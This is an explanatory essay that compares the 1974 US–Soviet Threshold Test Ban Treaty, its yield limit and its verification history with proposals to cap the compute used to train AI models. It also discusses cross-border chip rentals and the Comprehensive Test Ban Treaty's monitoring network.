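# From two nuclear superpowers to many firms and states: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a model for capping AI training compute

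## What a yield cap and a compute cap limit, and whom they bind

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed both states to keep testing nuclear weapons underground as long as no single test had a yield above 150 kilotons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on July 3, 1974, and it entered into force on December 11, 1990. Some researchers have since proposed a rule of the same form for artificial intelligence (AI), called a compute cap. Developers could keep training AI models as long as no model took more than a stated amount of computation. In this field, "compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation a task uses.

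### Yield and the kiloton

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases. One kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues put the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons, give or take 3, in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, so a test at the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit could be about ten times as powerful.

A limit on yield also needs a rule about what counts as one test, since a state could otherwise present one large test as several small ones. Under the protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), explosions at a test site count as one test if they all occur inside a circle two kilometers across and within a tenth of a second. The yield of that test is the sum of their yields.

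### The size of a training run

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, numbers that determine a model's output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those parameters. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or improves it in other ways. Inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests, and it does not change the parameters.

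The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps in it, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares FLOP to the distance a car has traveled and FLOP per second to how fast it is going. A compute cap limits the total FLOP, so even a slow machine can exceed it if it runs long enough.

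These machines are AI chips, processors built mainly for training and running AI models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they rely on total computing capacity instead. They measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up sixteen binary digits), so a faster chip counts as more than one.

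A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Chips in real training runs fall well short of full speed, but at half speed 1,000 H100s would finish in a little over three weeks, while sixteen would take about four years. A developer who wants to exceed a cap of this size within a useful time therefore needs a large number of chips working together. The developer can rent thousands of them from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity in its data centers.

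A compute cap also needs a rule for what to count, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier trials and everything that follows. The European Union's AI Act counts cumulatively, including fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, and the generation of artificial training data. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a company uses 8 × 10^24 on pre-training and 4 × 10^24 on post-training, it is under the cap when only pre-training counts but a fifth over it when both do. Scher and colleagues address this by setting a separate, lower limit for post-training.

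### What each cap forbids

A yield cap forbids nuclear weapon tests above a set explosive energy, which was 150 kilotons under the 1974 treaty. It allows smaller tests and does not limit how many weapons a state owns. A compute cap forbids training any AI model with more than a set number of FLOP. It allows smaller training runs and does not by itself limit how many chips anyone owns or how much inference they run. Published proposals set the cap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

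A compute cap is easier to obey than a yield cap. A training run lasts for weeks or months at a fairly predictable rate, so the operator can work out in advance on which day it will reach the cap and stop the day before. The designers of a nuclear explosion learn only afterwards whether it stayed within the planned yield. But a compute cap is harder to keep meaningful, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same number of operations, whereas the energy in 150 kilotons was the same in 1990 as in 1974. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their proposed limit will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. A fixed cap would then permit more capable models each year, unless the parties had agreed on a way to lower it.

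No compute cap is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals for governing compute at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding on AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that concerned human involvement in military decisions. His account, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentioned no limit on training.

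Some laws use FLOP thresholds, but a developer that crosses one may still train the model and only takes on duties, such as reporting to a regulator or evaluating the model for dangerous abilities. Pistillo and colleagues defend only this use. They argue that the amount of compute is a rough indicator of how harmful a model may be, so a threshold should work as a filter that selects models for a closer look. The roughness matters more under a cap, which would block a harmless model entirely, while a filter would only make its developer spend some time and money on paperwork.

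### The party, the bound actor and the checker

A yield or compute cap involves three roles. A party is a state that has joined the treaty and is responsible under international law for complying with it. The bound actor is whoever sets off the explosion or runs the computation, and so must in practice stay under the limit. The third role is that of the body that checks whether the bound actor has stayed under it.

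Under the 1974 treaty, two governments filled all three roles of promisor, tester and verifier. The American government made the promise and conducted the American tests, and the Soviet government checked them. For Soviet tests, the roles were reversed. The protocol therefore uses the terms "Testing Party" and "Verifying Party", but has no term for a tester that is not itself a party to the treaty.

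Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* requires each side "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" tests above the limit at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The promise not to carry out tests covers a government's own conduct, while the promises to prohibit and prevent them cover what other people do on its territory. Those last two promises added little in 1974, because no private company in either country had a nuclear weapon to test. They would matter much more in a compute cap, because companies train the largest AI models. A state that joined one would mostly be promising that those companies will comply, and to keep that promise it would need domestic law and officials able to apply it.

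The roles are split further when the work crosses borders. A company in country A might train a model on rented chips in country B that belong to a firm from country C. In one such deal, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use around 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani, a cloud provider that Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) describes as Singapore-founded, operates the chips. It told the Journal that its customers do not own the chips and have no claims over them. ByteDance reportedly wants the capacity for research and development and for serving customers abroad, so an unknown part of it would go to inference, which a cap on training would not limit.

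Suppose that a compute cap exists and that ByteDance trains a model above it in Malaysia. The cap limits what ByteDance may do, but the treaty's wording determines which state has broken its promise. The 1974 wording ties each state's obligation to places, so Malaysia would be responsible. If Malaysia had never joined, no party would be in breach, even with China and Singapore both in the treaty. To close that gap, the drafters could make each state responsible for its companies' conduct abroad, which would bring in China, or for what its cloud providers rent out, which would bring in Singapore. No single state could take every enforcement step. China can punish the company, Malaysia can enter the building or cut off its power, and Singapore may be able to order the provider to end the lease.

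Any one of them may also not know enough to act. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but the customer may be using other providers as well. The company in the earlier example could do its pre-training in one country and its post-training in another, and neither provider would see more than 10^25 FLOP.

Even the customer's identity can be unclear from outside. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced chips in a Norwegian data center to ByteDance through the filings of Nscale, a British cloud provider preparing to sell shares in the United States. The filings did not directly mention ByteDance. Nscale's contract was with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, so a Norwegian official who had only the contract would have seen a Singaporean customer.

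States outside this chain can also act on it. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips in foreign data centers. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. In the Malaysian case, the United States is not home to the user, the data center or the owner, but it may have more control than any of the states that are, because it can restrict chip exports. The rule restricts who may rent chips but doesn't limit the size of a training run, so it isn't a compute cap. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the department will enforce the rule.

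### Watching from outside and going in

One of the two basic ways that parties to an arms treaty check on each other is through national technical means, which are a state's own instruments for watching other countries from outside their borders, such as satellites and seismometers. A distant seismometer can record the waves that an underground explosion sends through the earth. Under the 1974 treaty, each side relied on such instruments and promised not to interfere with the other's.

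On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where the limited activity happens. Under the protocol that took effect in 1990, each side could send personnel to the other's test site to collect their own data and confirm the figures the testing side had supplied.

Unlike an underground nuclear test, a training run produces no seismic signal. Satellite images can show a large data center and the heat it gives off, which lets an analyst estimate roughly how many chips are inside, but not how many operations went into a particular model. Heavy use of the chips doesn't prove training either, because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, inference for a widely used model can consume several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training did. A state verifying a compute cap would therefore depend much more on access to the building, or on devices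 in the chips that could report their activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance. That leaves inspectors, who in the Malaysian example would have to enter a private firm's premises, in a country that may not have joined the agreement, to examine a foreign customer's work.

The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier task in 1974. They were similar nuclear powers, ran the tests themselves at a few declared sites, and could monitor each other from outside. No third state was in a position to undo the agreement soon. A compute cap would have to bind companies and cloud providers in many countries, with very different numbers of chips and unequal means of checking on one another. Which features of a treaty between two similar states would still work for so many unequal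 actors?

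## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974–1990: a cap between two similar states

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks, because Nixon was due in Moscow for a summit and wanted something to sign. He and Brezhnev had hoped for a new agreement on long-range missiles. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, neither leader could get his own government to agree on what its future nuclear forces should look like, so the missile agreement would not be ready in time. A limit on the size of underground tests was easier to agree on and would let both men call the summit a success.

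By the early 1970s both countries had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads, so neither military still had much need for very large tests. Big underground tests also caused diplomatic friction, because several had leaked radioactive material across borders and each government had complained to the other. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 permits nuclear testing only underground and prohibits such leaks.

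The talks took place in Moscow at the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program. Igor Morokhov, one of its deputy ministers, led the Soviet delegation, and Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador, led the American one. The Soviet side introduced one of its members, Aleksandr Zakharenkov, as a professor from a research institute, but he was the deputy minister in charge of the weapons complex. Everyone could tell from his seat next to Morokhov that he was important.

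The delegations agreed on the whole text except the yield limit. They had the treaty printed on official paper with a blank space for the number, and left Nixon and Brezhnev to fill it in.

### How the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons

The Soviet ministries originally wanted a schedule instead of a single limit. It would have allowed one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of about 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Americans would not discuss it. Soviet diplomats also saw problems with it, because checking such a complicated schedule would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept, and a treaty that permitted megaton explosions would have been hard to defend abroad.

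Accounts of what happened next disagree. William Hyland, who had been Henry Kissinger's deputy on the National Security Council, said ten years later that the American military had asked for 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this too high and settled on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He then had second thoughts and got Nixon to propose 150 at the summit. Brezhnev conferred with two colleagues in another room, then came back and accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until one of those colleagues, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down.

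In van der Vink and Paine's account, the United States raised its proposed cap during the summit. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon opened with 100. Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviet side could answer, because he had heard overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150.

In neither account did anyone choose 150 kilotons because it was the lowest limit the other side could check. Van der Vink and Paine say that seismic stations outside the testing country could also have readily monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons. They think 150 was chosen mostly because it would disrupt the American weapons program least.

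### The treaty and its first protocol

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* has five short articles. The limit applied from March 31, 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Each side also promised to hold as few tests as it could and to keep negotiating to end them all. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

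The 1974 text gave neither side any right to visit the other. Each would watch with its own instruments, and could ask questions if it saw something suspicious. To make watching from a distance accurate enough, the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed the same day, required each side to hand over information that until then had been secret:

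- the coordinates of the boundaries of each test site, and of each geologically distinct testing area inside it
- the properties of the rock in each area, such as its density, its water content and the speed at which seismic waves pass through it
- the coordinates of each test, once it had taken place
- the yield, date, time, depth and location of two tests in each area, for calibration

The calibration tests were the most useful item because foreign seismologists who know an explosion's true yield can compare it with the signal they recorded and work out how signals from that area convert into kilotons. The yields had to be as close to 150 kilotons as possible and never below 15, though neither side had to hold a test just for this purpose. The rock data also helped in estimating yields. A White House fact sheet, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, explained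 that the signal from a given explosion varies with the density of the rock and the water in it, and that the coordinates would help analysts place each test in the right geological setting.

But the protocol did not require either government to share most of this information, including calibration yields, until both had ratified the treaty and exchanged their ratification documents.

The protocol also confined all weapon tests to the declared areas. But the Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions for other purposes, such as hollowing out underground gas stores and putting out burning gas wells, and nobody could reliably distinguish these from weapon tests. So the negotiators agreed to count any explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test and to cover explosions anywhere else in a separate agreement.

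That agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, took another year and a half to negotiate. It limited single explosions to the same 150 kilotons and groups of explosions to a total of 1,500 kilotons. Because these explosions happened in scattered places where foreign seismologists had no experience of the rock, the treaty let each side send observers to any group explosion above 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union therefore agreed to foreign observers on its territory in 1976, but it did not sign a protocol letting them into its weapon test sites until 1990.

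The last problem was that a test could exceed the cap by accident. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet side pointed out that designers might plan for 145 kilotons and get more than 150. The two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which people in the field call the "whoops clause".

### Large tests before the limit took effect

The long delay before March 1976 was meant to give negotiators time for the agreement on peaceful explosions, but it also let both countries finish their large tests. In those months the United States tested prototypes of new warheads and bombs with yields of about 300 to 1,050 kilotons, or two to seven times the coming limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, told Congress in 1987 that these tests had produced enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and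 the B83 bomb. American planners normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

According to van der Vink and Paine, this at first made doubts about the yield of later tests less alarming, because each side assumed the other already had the data for its next generation of weapons. It also means the cap did not stop either country from building the weapons it was then planning.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

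A seismologist who wants to know the yield of a distant explosion first works out its magnitude from the P waves, which travel through the body of the earth and usually arrive first. The formula is

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

where A is the largest amplitude in the first few seconds of the recording, T is the duration of one wave cycle, and C corrects for the distance the waves have traveled. The seismologist averages the results from many stations and converts the average into a yield q, in kilotons, with a second formula:

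magnitude = a + b log q + bias correction

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. The United States has classified the values it uses, but it derived the original relationship from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath test sites.

This correction matters a great deal for Soviet tests. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs more of the energy of passing waves than the rock under the Soviet sites, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada. If the Soviet signal is stronger by d magnitude units, an analyst who leaves out the correction overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(d/b), so a small error in magnitude produces a large error in kilotons.

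American scientists had known this since the mid-1960s from one of their own tests. LONGSHOT, a 1965 explosion on an Alaskan island, had an announced yield of 80 kilotons. When analysts put its magnitude into the Nevada formula, they got 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced yield. With an error of that size, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 560 kilotons, and a 40-kiloton test would appear to be at the limit. The right correction for Kazakhstan was a separate question, but the error would go in the same direction.

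The accusations began soon after the limit took effect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes a test on Novaya Zemlya in August 1978 with an apparent yield above 200 kilotons as the first in a series that the United States called violations. Between 1976 and early 1985, Washington sent Moscow 13 inquiries about tests that seemed too large, and Moscow sent Washington 8. The two governments handled the inquiries quietly, but American officials began calling Soviet violations "likely", and this became a public argument against ratifying the treaty.

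Several seismologists thought the charge was wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failure to allow properly for differences between the test sites had led to overestimated Soviet yields and false claims of cheating. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* calculated yields for Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 that had released little of the stress already stored in the rock, then used the results to recalibrate the P-wave scale for Kazakhstan. It too found a large bias.

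Even with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still come out above 150 kilotons. This isn't good evidence of cheating, because the estimates scatter. Some scientists expected distant seismic stations to estimate yields to within a factor of 1.3 once a test site had been calibrated. If so, a test at exactly 150 kilotons could register anywhere from about 115 to 195, and a country that often tests just below the limit will produce some readings above it. Van der Vink and Paine report that every Soviet test fell within the 90 percent confidence range for a yield of 150 kilotons or less.

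Critics, however, argued from the same scatter that if a test within the limit could register at 190 kilotons, a country could conduct a real 190-kiloton test and claim that it had complied. From 1983 the Reagan administration argued that distant seismic measurement was not accurate enough for effective verification, and it pressed for a method that would put American instruments next to Soviet explosions.

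### Sixteen years to ratification

The calibration yields in the 1974 protocol would have reduced this uncertainty. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, so it did not receive them. Senators had opposed ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, which the data would have made easier. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

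Van der Vink and Paine think verification was largely a pretext, and that presidents with opposite aims all had other reasons to leave the treaty alone. Jimmy Carter, president from 1977, took it out of the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the smaller agreement. Treaties need two thirds of the Senate, so a third of the senators plus one could have forced such conditions. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush opposed any further limits on testing. Both presidents described ratification as a necessary first step, but early ratification would have drawn attention to what the next step might be.

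Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted testing to end, and the article is openly critical of the Reagan administration. Its account of the delay is still persuasive, because the dispute over Soviet yields cannot explain why Carter set the treaty aside. The administration overstated the uncertainty about those yields, but the uncertainty was real, since analysts on both sides could not confidently convert the signals into kilotons.

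The deadlock ended after the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a test at their sites in a joint experiment in 1988. The experiment made a new protocol possible, and the two governments signed it on June 1, 1990. The Senate gave its unanimous consent on September 25, and the treaty entered into force on December 11.

Both countries appear to have kept to the limit from 1976 onward without inspectors at each other's test sites. But they kept arguing about compliance until each had won the right to measure large tests on the other's territory, even though both governments already had excellent instruments and decades of experience with nuclear tests.

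### What the 1990 protocol allowed

The first protocol has five numbered paragraphs. Its replacement has more than ten long sections and covers details as minor as the diameter of rock samples. Under the replacement, each side's rights depended on the yield the other planned for its test.

| Planned yield | Rights of the verifying side |
|---|---|
| 35 kilotons or less | None automatically |
| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | On-site inspection |
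| Above 50 kilotons | Seismic measurement at three stations on the tester's territory, plus either hydrodynamic measurement or on-site inspection |

The Reagan administration had wanted hydrodynamic measurement. In this method, inspectors place cables in a hole close to the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock, and the cables record its position as it moves. The wave's speed near the explosion depends on the yield, and measuring it there avoids the distortion that thousands of kilometers of rock would add. The protocol used the term "on-site inspection" in a narrow sense that did not include measuring the explosion. Inspectors examined the hole, the rock and the outside of the container beforehand so that their colleagues at home could interpret the seismic signal better.

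For seismic measurement, the United States opened stations in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington State to Soviet inspectors, and the Soviet Union opened stations at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk to American inspectors. The inspectors could install their own instruments there. Stations on the same continent as the explosion can pick up a type of wave that travels well through continental crust but dies out quickly under an ocean.

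Verification required months of notice. By June 1 each year, each side had to declare how many tests above 35 kilotons and how many above 50 kilotons it planned for the following year. If the other side had a right to check a test, the testing side had to give the test's date, location, depth and rock type at least 200 days ahead. The other side then had 20 days to choose its verification methods. A hydrodynamic team could have up to 35 people on site, or 45 for a complicated test, and at least two of them had to be fluent in the host's language.

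Even if a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in one of the first five years, the other could make hydrodynamic measurements at two of that country's largest tests. This guaranteed minimum kept a country from avoiding inspection by planning smaller explosions, and it supplied measured yields for calibrating the distant instruments.

Much of the protocol limits what inspectors could learn. They could measure the outside of the container but had no right to look inside. The host could insist on taking the photographs itself. A device on the cables blocked any signal unrelated to the yield, because such signals might reveal how a weapon works. After the test the inspectors made two identical copies of their recordings, and the host picked one to keep. The host also kept "exclusive control" of the test and did not have to delay it if the inspectors' equipment failed.

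American officials still worried about these visits. Before the Senate voted, its Intelligence Committee held a briefing on the counterintelligence risks with officials from the FBI, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Nevada Test Site, among others.

The rights came too late to be of much use, and American teams never measured a Soviet test under the treaty. The rights applied only to tests from June 29, 1991, 200 days after the treaty entered into force. The last Soviet test had taken place on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before entry into force. In June 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced two more tests at Semipalatinsk for later that year, and the United States said it would send inspectors. But the site closed in August, and in October Gorbachev suspended all Soviet testing.

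The United States declared two Nevada tests for 1991 that were large enough for inspection, and the Soviet Union said it would monitor them. Congress then suspended American testing in the autumn of 1992. The inspection system could therefore be used for only about fifteen months, and only at one of the two countries' sites. This is too little experience to show whether the system would have caught a determined cheater over many years.

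### The five conditions

The history of the treaty suggests five conditions on which it relied:

1. The states ran the limited activity themselves.
2. The two sides were alike, so that the same limit cost both about the same.
3. The activity took place at a few declared sites.
4. Each side could watch the other and had similar access to offer in return.
5. No third state could soon undo the bargain.

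We cannot tell from one treaty whether all five were necessary. But all five were at least roughly present in 1974, and each removed a problem the negotiators would otherwise have had to solve.

Both governments ran their own tests. The man responsible for the Soviet weapons complex took part in the negotiations, so the negotiators did not have to guess what the testers would accept. American testing was less centralized on paper, since the University of California operated the Livermore laboratory under contract. But the federal government owned the laboratory and the test site and paid for the work, and no contractor could set off a nuclear explosion on its own authority. Neither state needed to license or fine anyone to keep its promise, and Gorbachev could suspend testing in October 1991 by giving an order.

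The two states had similar arsenals, as their testing records show. The United States exploded a 15-megaton device in 1954 and the Soviet Union one of about 50 megatons in 1961, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). Between 1969 and 1973, the United States held about seven tests above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union held 18. From the start of the limit to ratification, they carried out roughly 220 and 278 underground explosions respectively. Both had mature weapons that would keep working without further large tests, and neither had to fear that the cap would keep it behind the other.

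The Soviet Union could continue large tests more easily than the United States. Explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, and protests and environmental concerns had made the alternative site in Alaska difficult to use. The Soviet Union had Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island far from any large city, where American analysts thought it had conducted underground tests of up to about three megatons. The Soviet military was giving up an option that the Americans had already partly lost. Van der Vink and Paine suspect this was one reason the 150-kiloton limit appealed to Washington. Moscow accepted the limit anyway, which makes sense if Soviet designers needed few large tests by then.

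The cap hardly interfered with either side's plans, and it interfered less over time. More accurate missiles needed less explosive power to destroy a target, and designers got better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from a smaller test. The treaty is therefore limited evidence about caps in general, because it doesn't show that the two rivals would have accepted one that interfered with their plans.

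The 1990 protocol named only three test sites: the Nevada Test Site for the United States, and Novaya Zemlya and Semipalatinsk for the Soviet Union. A country that wanted to open another had to give twelve months' notice. Cheating elsewhere was hardly practical, because seismic stations all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion and identify it as nuclear. A violator would have had to exceed the limit at a declared site, where the other side already knew the rock and only had to estimate the size of the explosion. Rules took longer to agree on without a short list of sites. Peaceful nuclear explosions took place all over the Soviet Union, and the rules for them took about 25 times as long to negotiate as the main treaty.

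A government could still lose the use of a site it had declared. Semipalatinsk is in Kazakhstan, where two accidental releases of radioactive gas in 1989 set off a protest movement. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records that the protests forced the Soviet government to cancel 11 of its 18 planned tests that year. The protocol that the two governments signed in mid-1990 listed Semipalatinsk as a Soviet site, but by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up and the site belonged to independent Kazakhstan.

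Each side could also monitor the other's tests without asking permission. According to *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site*, Soviet seismologists had recorded Nevada explosions continuously since 1960 at the Borovoye station, and with digital instruments since 1965. The United States had its own records of Soviet tests. Neither side relied on an international agency or a friendly country's data, and both could tell at once if a large test took place.

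When the two states' instruments proved insufficient, each could offer the other access to its test sites. The 1990 protocol gave each side three seismic stations, teams of the same size and the same notice periods. These equal terms probably kept the demands reasonable, since Soviet inspectors would have in Nevada any right the Americans claimed in Kazakhstan. Agreement would have been much harder if only one side had had test sites worth visiting, or if only one had known how to use the measurements.

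The last condition concerns countries outside the treaty. Britain, France and China were also testing nuclear weapons, and India had carried out its first test less than seven weeks before the treaty was signed in Moscow. The 150-kiloton limit didn't bind any of them, but a large French or Chinese test did little to change the balance between the far bigger American and Soviet arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the limit for fourteen years while other countries went on testing.

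American lawmakers took a different view when they considered ending tests altogether. The 1992 law that suspended US testing also permanently ended it after 1996, unless another nation was still testing by then. A state that can still test at up to 150 kilotons has less reason to worry about what a smaller nuclear power is doing than a state that has given up testing entirely.

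## Nuclear testers outside the treaty, and the later test ban open to all states

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not bind Britain, France, China or India, but Britain could not exceed the limit in practice because it no longer had its own test site. It had exploded bombs of up to 3,000 kilotons in the Pacific in the 1950s, then moved its testing to Nevada under a defense agreement with the United States. Atomic Archive's *United Kingdom's Nuclear Tests* lists 24 British tests there, the largest at 140 kilotons.

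A British explosion above 150 kilotons in Nevada would have been an American violation, because it would have taken place on American territory. The 140-kiloton figure covers the whole Nevada series, which began in March 1962 according to the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, so British designers may never have wanted a larger test there, but they could not have held one under the treaty. Similarly, a company renting chips in a country that had joined a compute cap would have to stay under the cap even if its own government had refused to join.

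France had its own test site in French Polynesia. Australia and New Zealand had gone to the International Court of Justice to stop French atmospheric tests there, and in 1974 France announced that it would hold all future tests underground. The Arms Control Association attributes the decision to international pressure. The announcement addressed fallout but left France free to test at any yield.

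China went above 150 kilotons at least four times after the limit took effect in March 1976.

| Date | Estimated yield | Multiple of the 150-kiloton limit |
|---|---|---|
| November 1976 | About 4,000 kilotons | 27 |
| October 16, 1980 | 200 to 1,000 kilotons | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Between 1986 and 1990 | 250 kilotons | 1.7 |
| May 21, 1992 | About 660 kilotons | 4.4 |

Estimates of the tests' yields vary widely. EBSCO's *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test* gives a wide range for the 1980 test, while The National Interest's *China's Nuclear Weapons* puts it at one megaton. News reports gave one megaton for the 1992 test, but Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) cites analysts who thought it was closer to 660 kilotons, and Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* gives the same figure. Even the lowest of these estimates is above the limit.

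Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union abandoned the limit in response. China had about 300 nuclear weapons in April 1990, according to an article hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, while the two superpowers each had tens of thousands. China was also catching up with them technically. The 1976 explosion tested a warhead for the DF-5, a long-range missile, and both superpowers had exploded devices at least that large before 1962. A Chinese test could therefore be 27 times the limit without giving China anything the other two lacked.

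China held 11 tests between 1991 and 1996, more than in the previous ten years combined. The Wisconsin Project says China wanted smaller and more potent warheads before it lost the chance to test underground. The United States and the Soviet Union had similarly rushed their large tests before March 1976. This time the coming rule was a complete ban, which China was expected to join.

### From a limit for two states to a ban for all

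Diplomats had been trying to end all nuclear testing since the 1950s. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The two countries tried again with Britain from 1977 to 1980, but those talks also failed. In 1994 negotiations began at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus.

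India refused to consent to the draft, partly because the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification. The talks ended on August 9, 1996, without agreement. According to *30 years later* (2026), by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on September 10, an unusual way to finish a disarmament treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

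The first article of the later test ban extends the 1974 promise to every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose, according to the text in NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Parties also promise not to cause, encourage or take part in an explosion by anyone else, so a member may not help a non-member to test.

A ban on explosions of every size removed two problems that had troubled the 1974 negotiators. Nobody had to tell peaceful explosions from weapon tests, because the treaty forbids both. Seismologists had to show only that a nuclear explosion had taken place, not whether it was 140 kilotons or 160. But they now had to find very small explosions, which are much easier to hide than one near 150 kilotons.

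The other new difficulty was that most members would have no way to check whether others were complying, since few of the states that joined in or after 1996 had instruments comparable to the two superpowers'.

### How the shared monitoring network works

The treaty set up the International Monitoring System, a network with four kinds of station. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the planned numbers.

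| Type of station | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the earth |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also detect noble gases | Radioactive material in the air |

Sixteen laboratories that support the radionuclide stations bring the total to 337 facilities. More than 90 percent were in service by November 2026, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

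The stations are meant to work together. Seismic stations can show when and where an explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but a large conventional explosion also shakes the ground. Radioactive material in the air is better evidence that the explosion was nuclear. Noble gases are especially useful after an underground test because they can seep out through rock that traps solid particles.

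Host countries build and run the stations with help from the secretariat of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The stations send their recordings to the organization's International Data Center, also in Vienna, which processes them and passes them to the member states. Members fund the organization in shares adapted from the scale for United Nations dues, so rich countries pay the most, but host countries generally cover the ordinary running costs of their auxiliary seismic stations.

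A state can use the data without ratifying the treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the organization installed an advanced data system in Yemen in April 2025. Yemen has signed the treaty but is not on the page's list of states that have ratified it.

The test ban's monitoring network helps states that have no instruments of their own. Tonga, which ratified in July 2026, could not run seismic stations on every continent. As a member, it can see the network's recordings of an explosion in Nevada or on Novaya Zemlya without relying on an American or Russian account. By early 2024, twenty states had also signed agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, which gives a government some reason to take part even if it worries little about nuclear tests.

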